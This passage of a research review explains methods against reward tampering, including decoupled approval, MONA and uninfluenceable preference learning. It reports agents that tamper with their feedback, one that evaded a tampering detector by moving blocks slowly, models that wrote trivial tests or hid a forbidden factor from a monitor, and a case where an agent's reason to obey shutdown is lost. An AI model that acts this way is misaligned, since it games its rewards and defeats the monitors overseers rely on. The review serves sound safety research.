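The shift cancels only on average. Sometimes the assistant will flatter, ask about flattery and receive 1.3, and that update will favour flattery. If flattery added 100 to the next rating instead of 1, the true gap of 0.5 would remain, but the assistant would need far more ratings to find it.

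Independence at each step is also not always enough. Uesato and colleagues tested a version based on Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the rating for each action. The policy changes during training, and in periods when the agent mostly tampers, it also mostly asks about tampering. All the ratings from those periods are inflated, so the estimate for tampering rises more than the estimates for other actions, even though tampering and asking about it are independent at any given moment. Giving more weight to ratings of actions that the agent was unlikely to ask about corrects this.

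They tested this on a problem with two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, where the worthless action also added 10 to the next rating. In 98 of 100 runs with the correction, the agent's estimates favoured the good action more than 80 per cent of the time. This happened in 15 runs without the correction and in none with ordinary approval training. Checking only that the agent drew its queries separately would have missed this problem.

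### When flattery raises only its own rating

Customers might respond to flattery by wanting more of it, while their opinion of honest answers stays the same. Honest queries then always get 0.8. Flattering queries get 1.3 when the assistant has just flattered and 0.3 otherwise, for an average of

0.3 + p.

Honesty has the higher average when p is below 0.5, and flattery does when p is above 0.5. Training therefore amplifies whatever the assistant already tends to do. An assistant that starts by flattering 40 per cent of the time will tend to stop flattering, while one that starts at 60 per cent will tend to flatter more and more. The tipping point falls as the effect of flattery grows. It would be 10 per cent if flattery added 5 to its own rating, and 1 per cent if flattery added 50.

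Uesato and colleagues call actions like this "self-aggrandizing", and they think their assumption of a uniform shift is too strong for many real settings. They suspect decoupling may still work if the agent is unlikely enough to take such an action at each step, but they have not proved it. The example above supports their suspicion, at least for a model that rarely flatters to begin with. Ordinary training would favour flattery at any value of p, so decoupling is still an improvement.

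Some assumption about corruption is unavoidable. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved that if the reward can be corrupted in any way at all, no agent can reliably learn the true reward. For every reward function R with values between 0 and 1, there is an opposite one, 1 − R, and some corruption would make the two produce identical observations. An agent that does well under one does badly under the other, so every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. In one of their examples, a household robot gets full reward whenever it stands in the shower. It cannot tell whether the water has short-circuited its sensor or the reward for showering is right and the reward for baking cakes is wrong.

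The same paper introduced a more general form of decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state learns the value of another state chosen at random. This alone does not escape the impossibility result, because the agent cannot distinguish a world with no corruption from one where every state is corrupt in a consistent way. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most q states give false reports. If the agent can receive reports about each state from more than 2q states, the majority report is correct.

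For the assistant, this would mean that the opinions of 21 customers are enough if flattery has affected at most ten. The ten could have come to like all answers more or only flattering ones, so this approach works even when the shift in approval is not uniform. But it assumes that unaffected customers agree with one another and outnumber the rest. If the assistant has already talked to all its customers, there may be no such majority.

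### Collecting apples

Uesato and colleagues tested their method in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1. A large apple worth 10 sits behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to collect the small ones first.

The distance between two blocks in the agent's world encodes its feedback as a number, and the agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts every later reading in the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if any reading differed from the true value by more than 10.

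| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
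| Feedback the agent cannot tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent is roughly how often an agent moves them by accident. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matched that rate.

Most of the improvement came before decoupling. Switching from standard training to approval training, in which each action is trained only on its own rating, cut the policy-gradient agent's tampering from 78 to 18 per cent. The agent trained this way did not seek out the blocks, but if it came across one while collecting apples, it would throw the block to raise its rating and then resume collecting. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering.

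The figures are averages of only two training runs. Tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between runs, except under standard reinforcement learning, where they differed by 20. The fall from 18 to 6 per cent is therefore probably real, but the difference between 78 and 84 per cent may be chance. Returns varied by up to 1 point, so the increase from 13.4 without decoupling to 13.7 with it is no evidence that decoupling made the agent better at collecting apples.

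In a second task, policy-gradient agents tampered in 1 per cent of episodes with or without decoupling. The simulated overseer in that task had learned to disapprove of tampering, unlike the one in the first task. Decoupling seems to matter most when the overseer can't recognise tampering. The researchers also generated 1,000 small decision problems at random, with corruptions larger than the true rewards. The agent reached at least 80 per cent of its overseer's return in all of these problems with decoupled approval, but in 35 per cent of them with ordinary approval.

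### The detector that stopped working

Uesato and colleagues also tested a more obvious solution, a tampering detector, and their results give reason for caution. They trained a neural network to detect tampering from labelled examples. During the agent's training, they used the detector's estimated probability of tampering as a penalty and ended the episode if it passed 50 per cent. On an agent that had not trained against it, the detector worked almost perfectly, missing no episodes with tampering and stopping 98 per cent of all episodes.

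An agent trained against the detector eventually learned to evade it by spinning between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time, whereas earlier agents had carried one block away. It tampered without triggering the detector in 46 per cent of episodes. To the developers, the detector would have seemed to fix the problem early in training, but later the absence of detections would have been much weaker evidence that the agent wasn't tampering.

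Detection worked better when the agent had no incentive to evade the detector. When the agent learned from feedback it could not tamper with, adding the detector cut accidental tampering from 6 to 2 per cent. The researchers therefore recommend combining detection with methods like theirs. Developers could also keep a detector out of training and use it only to decide whether to release a system.

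### An overseer who already knows the answer

The overseer in these experiments was a neural network that had learned the task from true rewards sent through a channel nobody could tamper with. It rated every action the agent asked about. The experiments therefore test whether decoupling removes the incentive to tamper. They assume that good ratings are already available, so they have no bearing on the relocation objection.

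In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah defended one part of this set-up. He argued that when an assistant asks whether to overwrite the file that stores its ratings, the overseer only has to see that this wouldn't help the user. They don't need to recognise it as tampering or penalise it. This seems right for files, but persuasion is harder, because an overseer asked about a charming message that plays down the cost of a policy may approve it, thinking it would help the customer.

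The simulated overseer's ratings also took no human time. Most of the agents trained for about 100 million steps. A person who gave one rating per second for 2,000 hours a year would need about 14 years to rate every step of one such agent's training. Uesato and colleagues point to earlier approval methods that learned an Atari game and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, so the time needed in practice could be far shorter. For more complicated work, developers would probably still need a reward model, which would introduce errors.

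### Judging what never happened

Decoupling also makes each rating harder to give. An overseer can see what happened after an action the agent took, but often has to imagine what would happen after one it didn't take. This is easier if the actions are large and meaningful. People can say whether a robot should put a cup on the shelf, but not whether it should apply a certain voltage to its elbow. But a single large action may contain a whole plan for tampering, as with Arthur.

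Decoupling also doesn't help when customers have to read a flattering draft to rate it, because the query itself then tampers with the rating. Suppose reading the flattering draft raises the customer's opinion by 1 before they enter a rating, and the answer they received has no further effect. Flattering drafts then get 1.3 and honest ones 0.8, whichever answer the assistant sent.

Developers could describe the draft instead of showing it ("an answer that praises the customer's choice and omits an exclusion"), but someone would have to write an accurate description. If the assistant writes it, the assistant gets another chance to influence the rating.

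Persuasion with lasting effects can cause a further problem. If flattery permanently raised all of a customer's ratings by 1, the shift would still cancel. But if it permanently raised only the customer's ratings of flattery, flattery would get the higher average rating once the chance that the assistant had ever flattered this customer passed the tipping point of 0.5. An assistant that flatters in only 5 per cent of its answers has a 51 per cent chance of having done so within 14 answers.

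REALab does not include this case. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can use the blocks to shift all later feedback by a constant, but not to permanently raise the feedback for particular actions. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about an assistant that gradually teaches people to like what it does.

Decoupling also does not undo persuasion that has already happened, so the assistant will keep learning from customers whose views it changed by accident. Shah raised a similar concern about the experiments, where each episode began with the blocks back in place. Outside a simulation, there may be no way to reset the overseer. An agent that learns by trial and error must tamper at least once before training can withhold reinforcement for tampering, and even one instance may be too many. Shah was more hopeful about systems that reason about their actions in advance,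 since they might never tamper if they had no incentive to.

### Few tests in language models

Researchers have published few tests of decoupled approval in language models. In one of the closest, from *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) took approval from the outcomes that a frozen copy of a model went on to reach, and found that reward hacking came back. They regard this as conceptually related to decoupled approval, but it differs importantly because the ratings depended on what the agent had done.

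Suitable environments for a direct test now exist. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted a set of small grid-based safety tests into text. They trained open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the reward the models could observe, which widened the gap between that reward and a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. Finer credit for individual steps, prompts to explore and more randomness did not solve the problem. The researchers attribute the problem to models settling on a rewarding strategy before they discover a safer one. They did not report trying decoupled feedback, which might not help much with this cause, because a decoupled agent draws its queries from its own policy and so would seldom ask about a strategy it never tries.

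A good test also needs a model that tampers often enough for a reduction to be detectable. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses a 2024 experiment in which language models trained on increasingly exploitable tasks went on to rewrite their own reward functions in under 1 per cent of cases. Further training reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. According to the review, it is uncertain whether models would rewrite their reward functions under more natural conditions.

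Companies that hire people to rate a model's drafts already have a weak form of decoupling, since what the model tells its users does not affect the raters. Thumbs-up ratings from users, like those OpenAI added to GPT-4o's training, lack this separation. But training can still be distorted when the raters are separate from the users. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a small model so that its better answers to certain prompts tended to contain the word "AI" and its worse ones did not. An AI judge then compared the model's best and worst answers to each prompt. In 41 per cent of the pairs only the preferred answer contained the word, and in 0.1 per cent only the rejected one did. After reinforcement learning on these preferences, nearly all of the model's answers contained the word, up from 19 per cent.

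When two answers were otherwise similar, the judge usually preferred the one without the word. The word spread anyway because it appeared in good answers, and choosing one answer over another doesn't show why it was preferred. Hahm and colleagues got the same kind of result with brand promotion and political propaganda. Decoupling would probably not have prevented this, because the distortion is in the answer being rated and would be there regardless of what the model had said to anyone else.

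## Training each step only on the overseer's forecast

In the apple-collecting experiments, tampering fell mostly because the researchers stopped training each action on the rewards that came after it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this change into a standalone method called MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The agent learns from each action's immediate reward and the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be, but never from what happens later.

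In state s, an ordinary agent chooses the action a with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards:

r(s, a) + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A MONA agent maximises

I(s, a) + A(s, a),

where I is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's approval. The optimisation is myopic because the sum stops at the present step, as it would if γ were 0. The approval is not myopic, because the overseer thinks about the future when giving it. A MONA agent can therefore learn long plans, but only if their steps look promising to the overseer along the way.

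The flattering assistant with returning customers lost 0.5 today but gained more than that from higher ratings later. Under MONA, only today's loss counts, so the assistant learns to be honest unless the overseer wrongly forecasts that flattery will be useful. But if flattery takes effect before the customer rates the answer, it still earns a higher immediate rating, and a MONA agent learns to flatter.

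### Hacks that need more than one step

Farquhar and colleagues define a single-step reward hack as an undesired action that earns a high reward by itself. In a multi-step reward hack, the high reward depends on at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, an agent might disable a sensor in one step and exploit the blind spot in a later one.

To show what MONA changes, they use the same kind of causal diagram that Everitt and colleagues use to find incentives. Let sᵢ be the state that the action aᵢ directly brings about, and let T be the last step. When an ordinary agent takes the action aᵢ, it has an instrumental control incentive on

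sᵢ, …, s_T and rᵢ, …, r_T,

which is every state and reward from then on. A MONA agent has one only on

sᵢ, Iᵢ and Aᵢ.

The proof traces paths in the diagram from an agent's action to the rewards it maximises. An ordinary agent's action has such a path through each later state to the reward at that state. The MONA agent does not maximise later rewards when it chooses aᵢ, so it gains nothing through its effect on later states.

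A MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval Aᵢ. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it can gain by making a human rater think that its present action will turn out well. The models that Wen and colleagues studied misled their raters within a single answer, so MONA would not have removed their incentive to do so. David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, told the podcaster Daniel Filan in a 2025 interview that the usual training on human feedback is in a sense already MONA, because developers typically optimise one response at a time.

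The theorem also covers only what training rewards, so a model that has picked up goals elsewhere might still make long plans to achieve them.

Farquhar and colleagues think that limiting an agent to single-step hacks is progress. Their argument, which they call pragmatic, is that a single step gives the agent fewer ways to undermine its evaluation and less chance to reach situations that no human understands, and that developers can keep steps small enough to limit the damage. This argument seems weakest for persuasion, because one well-chosen message may be enough to sway the overseer.

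### Tests that are easy to pass

Their main experiment imitates a developer who cannot independently check an AI's work. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, received a programming problem in plain English and wrote ten tests for a solution. Another copy of the model graded whether each test was valid and correct, but was not told to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The first copy then wrote a program and received a reward based on the share of those tests the program passed.

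The grade for the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the program. Suppose thorough tests get a grade of 1 and easy ones 0.8, and the agent's program passes 60 per cent of the thorough tests but all of the easy ones. The total rewards are then

thorough tests: 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 = 0.7

easy tests: 0.1 × 0.8 + 1 = 1.08

Ordinary training therefore favours easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on that step's own grade, which is 0.1 for thorough tests and 0.08 for easy ones, so it favours thorough tests.

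Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with each method, using the same rewards. Ordinary training taught the agents to write correct but trivial tests. In Lindner's example, a test for a counting problem might check only that an empty list gives zero, so a program that always returns zero passes. The MONA agents had lower measured rewards, but their programs did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had kept out of training.

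Filan doubted that MONA deserved all the credit. A trivial test can be correct, so a grader that checks only correctness would rate it as highly as a thorough test, and nothing in MONA would steer the agent away from it. Lindner replied that nothing would push the agent towards it either. But he thought the MONA agents avoided trivial tests mainly because the grader slightly preferred thorough ones, without being told to. The researchers had not tried a grader that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner considers the slight preference realistic, since a human reviewer would also find ten near-identical tests odd. That seems fair, but it means the result depends partly on the approver's good sense.

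The agent was also weaker than its grader. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told the agent that it was a "bad programmer" to leave it room to improve. They did not give the grader this instruction. The experiment therefore does not show how MONA performs when the agent is more capable than its overseer, which is the case MONA is meant for.

Some agents found a single-step hack, a program that listed the expected answer to every test. MONA does nothing to prevent this. The researchers discouraged it by penalising long programs, which they could do because they could see the problem.

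In a second experiment, agents summarised loan applications and then decided on them from the summaries alone. Using the applicant's nationality could raise the reward, but the agents were not allowed to use it, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, nationality came to affect the decisions without setting off the monitor. The MONA agents scored about as well as an agent could without using nationality. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply.

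### The blocked camera

The programming and loan-decision tasks took only two steps each, so the researchers used a small grid to study longer plans. The agent's task is to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step that doesn't put one there. If it first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can then push both into the hole. Episodes last at most 50 steps, so the extra steps reduce the reward by less than 0.5, while the second box adds 1. Any agent that looks far enough ahead therefore gets more reward by blocking the camera.

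The simulated overseer rated each move by how well a policy that never blocks the camera would do from there. Such a policy would not exploit a blocked camera, so the overseer gave no credit for blocking it. A MONA agent trained on these ratings pushed in one box, as intended. The agent began to block the camera when the researchers let it look far enough ahead to count the reward from the second box. It could safely look further ahead when blocking the camera took more boxes.

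Random errors in the ratings did less harm than Lindner expected. The agent had to look ahead a little further to compensate, which narrowed the range of horizons that were both safe and effective. Even with large errors, though, a usable range remained. Lindner warned that random errors are fairly benign. An overseer who consistently overrated the first step of a hack would be more dangerous, and he considers it an open question whether real overseers do this.

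To check whether MONA worked only because its agents never discovered that they could block the camera, Farquhar and colleagues started one set of agents from a policy that always blocked it. Training with MONA removed this behaviour in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. This is good evidence that the change in incentives matters, at least in a grid this simple.

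### Why hacking returned when approval depended on outcomes

Developers might try to improve forecasts by letting a frozen copy of a model finish the task and seeing how well it does, but this can reward the agent for influencing the frozen copy. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications, rating each summary by the decision a frozen model made from it. The agent could no longer gain by cooperating with its future self, but it quickly learned to write summaries that steered the frozen model, and nationality affected the decisions again. In the causal diagram, this method adds a path from the summary through the frozen model's decision to the approval of the summary. Cutting off later rewards does not block this path, because the outcome now affects the agent's reward through the approval.

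They therefore rank ways of producing approval by how much each depends on outcomes. In the most cautious method, the overseer asks, "Would this action help me if I had to finish the job myself?" This excludes plans that the overseer could not carry out, so they expect that asking how useful the action looks if the agent continues will often be better. A prediction market would be riskier, because traders might correctly bet that an action will lead to a high reward without anyone pointing out that the reward comes from a hack. In the method that depends most on outcomes, the overseer watches the whole task and assigns the final reward back to each action, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

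More accurate forecasts are therefore not always safer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the reward that the best possible policy would go on to earn, the MONA agent also learns to earn as much reward as possible. This is reassuring if the reward is right. In the camera grid the reward is wrong, and forecasts based on the most successful camera-blocking policy would have taught the MONA agent to block the camera.

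Filan described the dangerous case as one where the overseer foresees that a step will lead to a high reward but not how the agent will get it. An overseer who can't foresee the reward gives the step no special credit, and one who sees the whole scheme objects to it. For example, an overseer might predict that a company set up by an AI will make a profit, without foreseeing that it will do so through fraud. Lindner thought such partial foresight was unlikely when people simply imagine what will happen next, but agreed that a prediction market could produce it. It seems more likely as overseers come to rely on AI forecasters, which may be good at predicting results they cannot explain.

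### Replacing the perfect approver

The overseer in the camera grid had nearly perfect knowledge of the task. Heath (2026) replaced it in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* with two simple classifiers trained on examples of the agent's moves. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

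| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approver | 0% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary training and perfect approval come from data that the original project released, so they are not an independent replication. The learned approver's figures come from a small pilot whose best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Heath ran most configurations only once. The agent never hacked, but it usually failed to push even one box into the hole, and Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Longer training might improve its performance, or might lead it to hack.

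These results show what developers would have to get right to use learned approvers with MONA, but they are too limited to show that the combination works badly. Heath argues that learned approval "does not 'solve' the oversight problem" but brings it back in another form, because the classifiers are imperfect models that an agent can exploit.

This is largely the relocation objection. MONA removes the agent's incentive to set up later rewards, but everything the agent learns about the future then has to come through the overseer. The overseer has to recognise promising actions in advance, whereas in ordinary training an overseer who can recognise a good result can leave the agent to work out which actions led to it. Recognising actions in advance is harder for the overseer where results are easy to check, and the extra work is worthwhile mainly where an agent could fake the results.

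The approver does not have to be perfect, since the camera agents coped with large random errors and the programming agents coped with a grader that was not told to consider coverage. But MONA cannot correct consistent errors, which also gave the "labelled good" hypothesis its advantage over "good".

### Ngo's doubts about myopia

In 2020, five years before the MONA experiments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that short-sighted training may not prevent long-term manipulation. Filan put one of Ngo's examples to Lindner, in which an AI is writing a book and a reviewer approves each paragraph by imagining how the book will continue. Suppose the finished book would contain propaganda in favour of AI. The reviewer might be persuaded by imagining it, or might notice only that the book will sell well. In either case the reviewer approves the opening paragraph, and training reinforces a plan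 to manipulate readers even though it rewards only one paragraph at a time.

Lindner accepted that such a plan could earn the highest possible approval, but argued that an agent is unlikely to learn it in training. Agents usually learn by small improvements, and the early steps of a manipulative plan tend to look odd to an overseer, so training would not favour them over sensible ones.

Filan then imagined an AI that designs chemicals and happens to produce one that makes people slightly woozy and content. The overseer imagines taking it, foresees feeling pleased and approves. Each slightly stronger version gets slightly more approval, so the AI reaches a harmful drug through small steps alone. Lindner had no argument to rule this out. He thought outcomes were inadvertently affecting the approval, because the overseer was approving a future in which they would be pleased without asking why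 they would be.

Lindner's reply is strongest for hacks like blocking a camera, where the first step has no visible purpose. It is much weaker for persuasion, which can begin with something the overseer likes and grow gradually. An overseer could refuse to treat their own future pleasure as a reason to approve an action, but they would then need another way to judge whether the action was good.

Farquhar and colleagues raise another concern, which they partly credit to Ngo, that an agent might think about its own situation and take a single step that commits its later selves to a plan. MONA's training gives the agent no reason to do this, but it might still select an agent that is good at its work in other ways and also happens to think like this.

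### The cost of looking only one step ahead

A MONA agent will almost always earn less measured reward than a well-trained ordinary agent, because it isn't maximising the total. It can still do better than its overseer. Suppose the approval of each action is an accurate forecast of the reward a human expert would earn from then on. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent choosing the action with the highest combined score then earns at least as much as the expert from every state, since it could always copy the expert's next action.

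They expect MONA to miss some brilliant ideas. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which baffled experts until they saw how well it worked. Filan, who follows computer Go, thought this was a poor example because Lee took the move seriously as soon as he saw it, and a strong professional might have rated it well. He thought some of the new opening moves that AI programs discovered would be harder to approve, because people see their point only after playing out about ten more moves. He suggested training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur to see how far it could surpass the amateur. This would directly measure how much performance MONA loses in a game where the reward is known to be correct.

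Lindner is optimistic because judging an idea is often easier than coming up with it. He can recognise an excellent research proposal that he would never have thought of himself. But *TASTE* found that safety researchers' preferences between proposals matched those of other researchers only about half the time. A MONA agent trained on one researcher's approval could become very good at writing proposals that this researcher likes but that are no better.

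Developers can recover some performance by choosing larger steps. Lindner would use the largest step in which the model could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan people could not undo. For example, a developer might judge a research agent's approach after an hour instead of waiting a day for the final result. Rohin Shah, MONA's senior author, would also show the overseer of a computer-using agent the immediate result of each action. An overseer who wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu could then approve going back, so the agent would be somewhat inefficient but not useless.

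Looking further ahead can make an agent choose worse, so there is no simple rule for how far ahead is safe. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, and another gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path, which totals 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and takes the second, which totals −91. A short-sighted agent can also stumble into a long hack if each stage happens to be rewarded early. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less likely than finding a hack by planning it, but they offer no guarantee. Lindner said they had not found assumptions they were happy with from which to prove one.

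The MONA team advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring instead. They thought MONA might still be worth its drawbacks where developers could not tolerate even rare hidden failures and did not trust their monitor to catch them all. When a reader asked why companies had not adopted it, Shah declined to speculate but said that there was little serious reward hacking yet and that MONA often lowers the measured reward. The argument for waiting is weaker now that Hacker-Opus has carried out multi-step attacks in simulated tests. By then, the MONA team had moved on to other projects and left others to test the method on realistic tasks.

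## Which preferences should count when the AI can change them

Short-horizon training limits what an agent can gain by changing people, but it also limits how far ahead the agent can plan. Other designs allow long plans and instead tie the agent's goal to preferences it has not influenced.

In direct learning, the agent treats what its user wants as an unknown fact and everything the user says or does as evidence about it. The best-known version is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016. Such an agent gains nothing by forging a rating, because a rating it wrote itself is not evidence of what the user wants. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, Everitt and Hutter conclude that a direct-learning agent would go to the user as soon as possible if it knew it could trust the user's correction. An agent that judges plans by its present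 reward function and ignores future changes does not avoid the user either, but it has no reason to seek the user out.

### Learning a goal or choosing one

An agent can ask sincere questions and still control what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal, so the child will score 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor".

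Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child can then choose a career by choosing whom to ask, and scores 10 by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this riggable, because the agent can push the process towards the goal it prefers.

Now suppose the parents always agree, and the child thinks "banker" and "doctor" equally likely. Asking either parent reveals something the child cannot change, so the process is uninfluenceable. Formally, let μ be a possible world and h the record of what the agent has done and seen. A process is uninfluenceable if the probability it gives to each reward function R has the form

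P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over all possible worlds. P(R | μ) describes which goal is right in each world, and nothing the agent does can alter it. The agent's actions affect only P(μ | h), its knowledge of which world it is in.

In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, so the child has an even chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent it asks. Armstrong and colleagues call this process unriggable, meaning that the average goal the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever it does. Unriggability is close to Armstrong's earlier rule of conservation of expected ethics. But the process is still influenceable. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother makes banking certainly right and asking the father makes medicine certainly right, and no fixed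 P(R | μ) can give both results.

An agent can exploit this gap. Suppose a coin toss decides whether it plays chess as white or black, and it gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch to be rewarded for losing instead. Whether or not it presses the switch, the reward is equally likely to be for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. The agent still presses the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

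A riggable process can even lead an agent to accept a loss under every goal it might learn. Suppose asking the mother costs the child 1 point under either career goal. The child still asks her, because doing so sets the easier goal and yields 10 − 1 = 9 points, more than the 1 point available from asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent never makes such a sacrifice if its learning process is unriggable, and that for every riggable process, the goals can be relabelled so that an optimal agent does.

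### What the overseer would have said

Counterfactual designs make a learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently. Suppose developers tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function someone writes and puts in an envelope an hour from now. The agent could write that reward function itself. If the developers instead tell it to maximise the reward function someone would have written if the agent had never been switched on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope.

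The general method needs a default policy, such as doing nothing or going straight to the user. The agent predicts what it would have learned by following this policy and adopts that as its goal, but it can still act differently. Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid. The father stands one square from the agent and the mother stands two squares away. The agent can collect money (worth 10 to a banker) or a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor), and each step subtracts 0.1 from its reward. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so the right goal is whatever she would say.

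| What the parents would say | Score the ordinary agent expects | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows. In the second, it avoids both parents and takes the money, because it counts banking as half right until it asks. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer.

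The counterfactual agent's advantage is partly built into the scoring. The mother's answer is correct only because the researchers chose a default policy that leads to her. If the default had been to walk to the father, his answer would have been correct. Choosing a default therefore involves choosing whose preferences count, and under what conditions.

### Gaining nothing by way of people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend this approach to anything that designers do not want an agent to use as a means to an end. They call part of the world "delicate" if designers cannot easily say what it should be like and deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The agent chooses the action a with the highest expected value of

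U(a, Z₀),

where U is its score and Z₀ is how the delicate part would have developed under a default action. Any benefit that reaches the score by changing Z is left out.

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and collects 10. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate, and evaluates its plans as if the person will stay put, takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, this agent takes the short path, and its objective gives no reward for helping them out.

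Farquhar and colleagues show that several designs already discussed fit this pattern and differ mainly in what they substitute for the delicate part. Current-preference evaluation keeps the reward function fixed at its present value, and decoupled approval substitutes another random draw from the agent's policy.

They also tested the method on a simulated recommender system whose users grow more interested in whatever it shows them. The method slowed the change in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing accuracy. But tastes still drifted, and did so somewhat even when the recommendations were random. Removing an agent's reason to change people is therefore enough only if its ordinary work doesn't change them much. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and say it seems hard to prove. They say it would probably fail, for example, if a user were most interested in content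 that would also radicalise them.

The method is also hard to apply outside a simulation. Designers cannot measure from experiments alone how much of an action's benefit came through the delicate part, except for effects that take a single step, so they must make further assumptions about cause and effect. They must also decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

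### When uninfluenced preferences mislead

Direct learning depends on a model of how people's words and actions relate to their wishes. Suppose an assistant is 90 per cent sure that a customer wants short summaries, and the customer asks for full ones. If the assistant believes that customers state their wishes correctly 95 per cent of the time, its confidence that the customer wants short summaries falls to 32 per cent. If it believes they do so 55 per cent of the time, its confidence falls only to 88 per cent, and it keeps writing short summaries.

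More data may not reveal this mistake, because the assistant never observes what the customer really wants. Everitt and Hutter point out that designers have to specify how wishes relate to feedback themselves. In 2018 Ryan Carey constructed cases in which a programmer's error removes such a system's reason to obey a shutdown command. This can happen even without fully updated deference, in which the agent stops deferring because it has learned all it can.

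With counterfactual designs, developers don't have to specify this link, because the agent can learn from experience how people update its goal. But the agent can ignore real corrections. Suppose the default is that the assistant was never switched on, and a customer complains that one of its summaries left out an exclusion. Without the assistant there would have been no summary to complain about, so the complaint doesn't change its goal. A default policy of writing cautious summaries would help a little, but the assistant would then learn only from complaints about cautious summaries. The corrections developers most need are often about something the AI did that nobody expected.

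Both designs can also lead an agent to pressure people for information. An agent that does better once it knows what its user wants has a reason to find out quickly, and Everitt and Hutter give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. Uninfluenceable learning stops an agent from steering the user's answer, but doesn't stop it from using coercion to get one.

These problems reflect a conflict between overseers' wish to modify a learning process while it is running and their wish to keep it from being rigged. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify in this way will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, developers would have to work out a great deal in advance, including exactly what counts as "asking" a "parent". Everitt and Hutter suggest a compromise in which the agent plans for what it may learn about its goal but ignores possible changes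 to the way it learns. It would then have no reason to resist its developers replacing a faulty learning process. This seems better, although the developers would still have to notice the fault.

### Eight answers to one case

People often want their preferences to be influenced, but all of these designs treat an AI's influence on them as contamination. A music teacher changes what a pupil enjoys, and a doctor's honest warning can change what a patient wants for dinner. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what an AI should aim for when the person's standards can change along the way.

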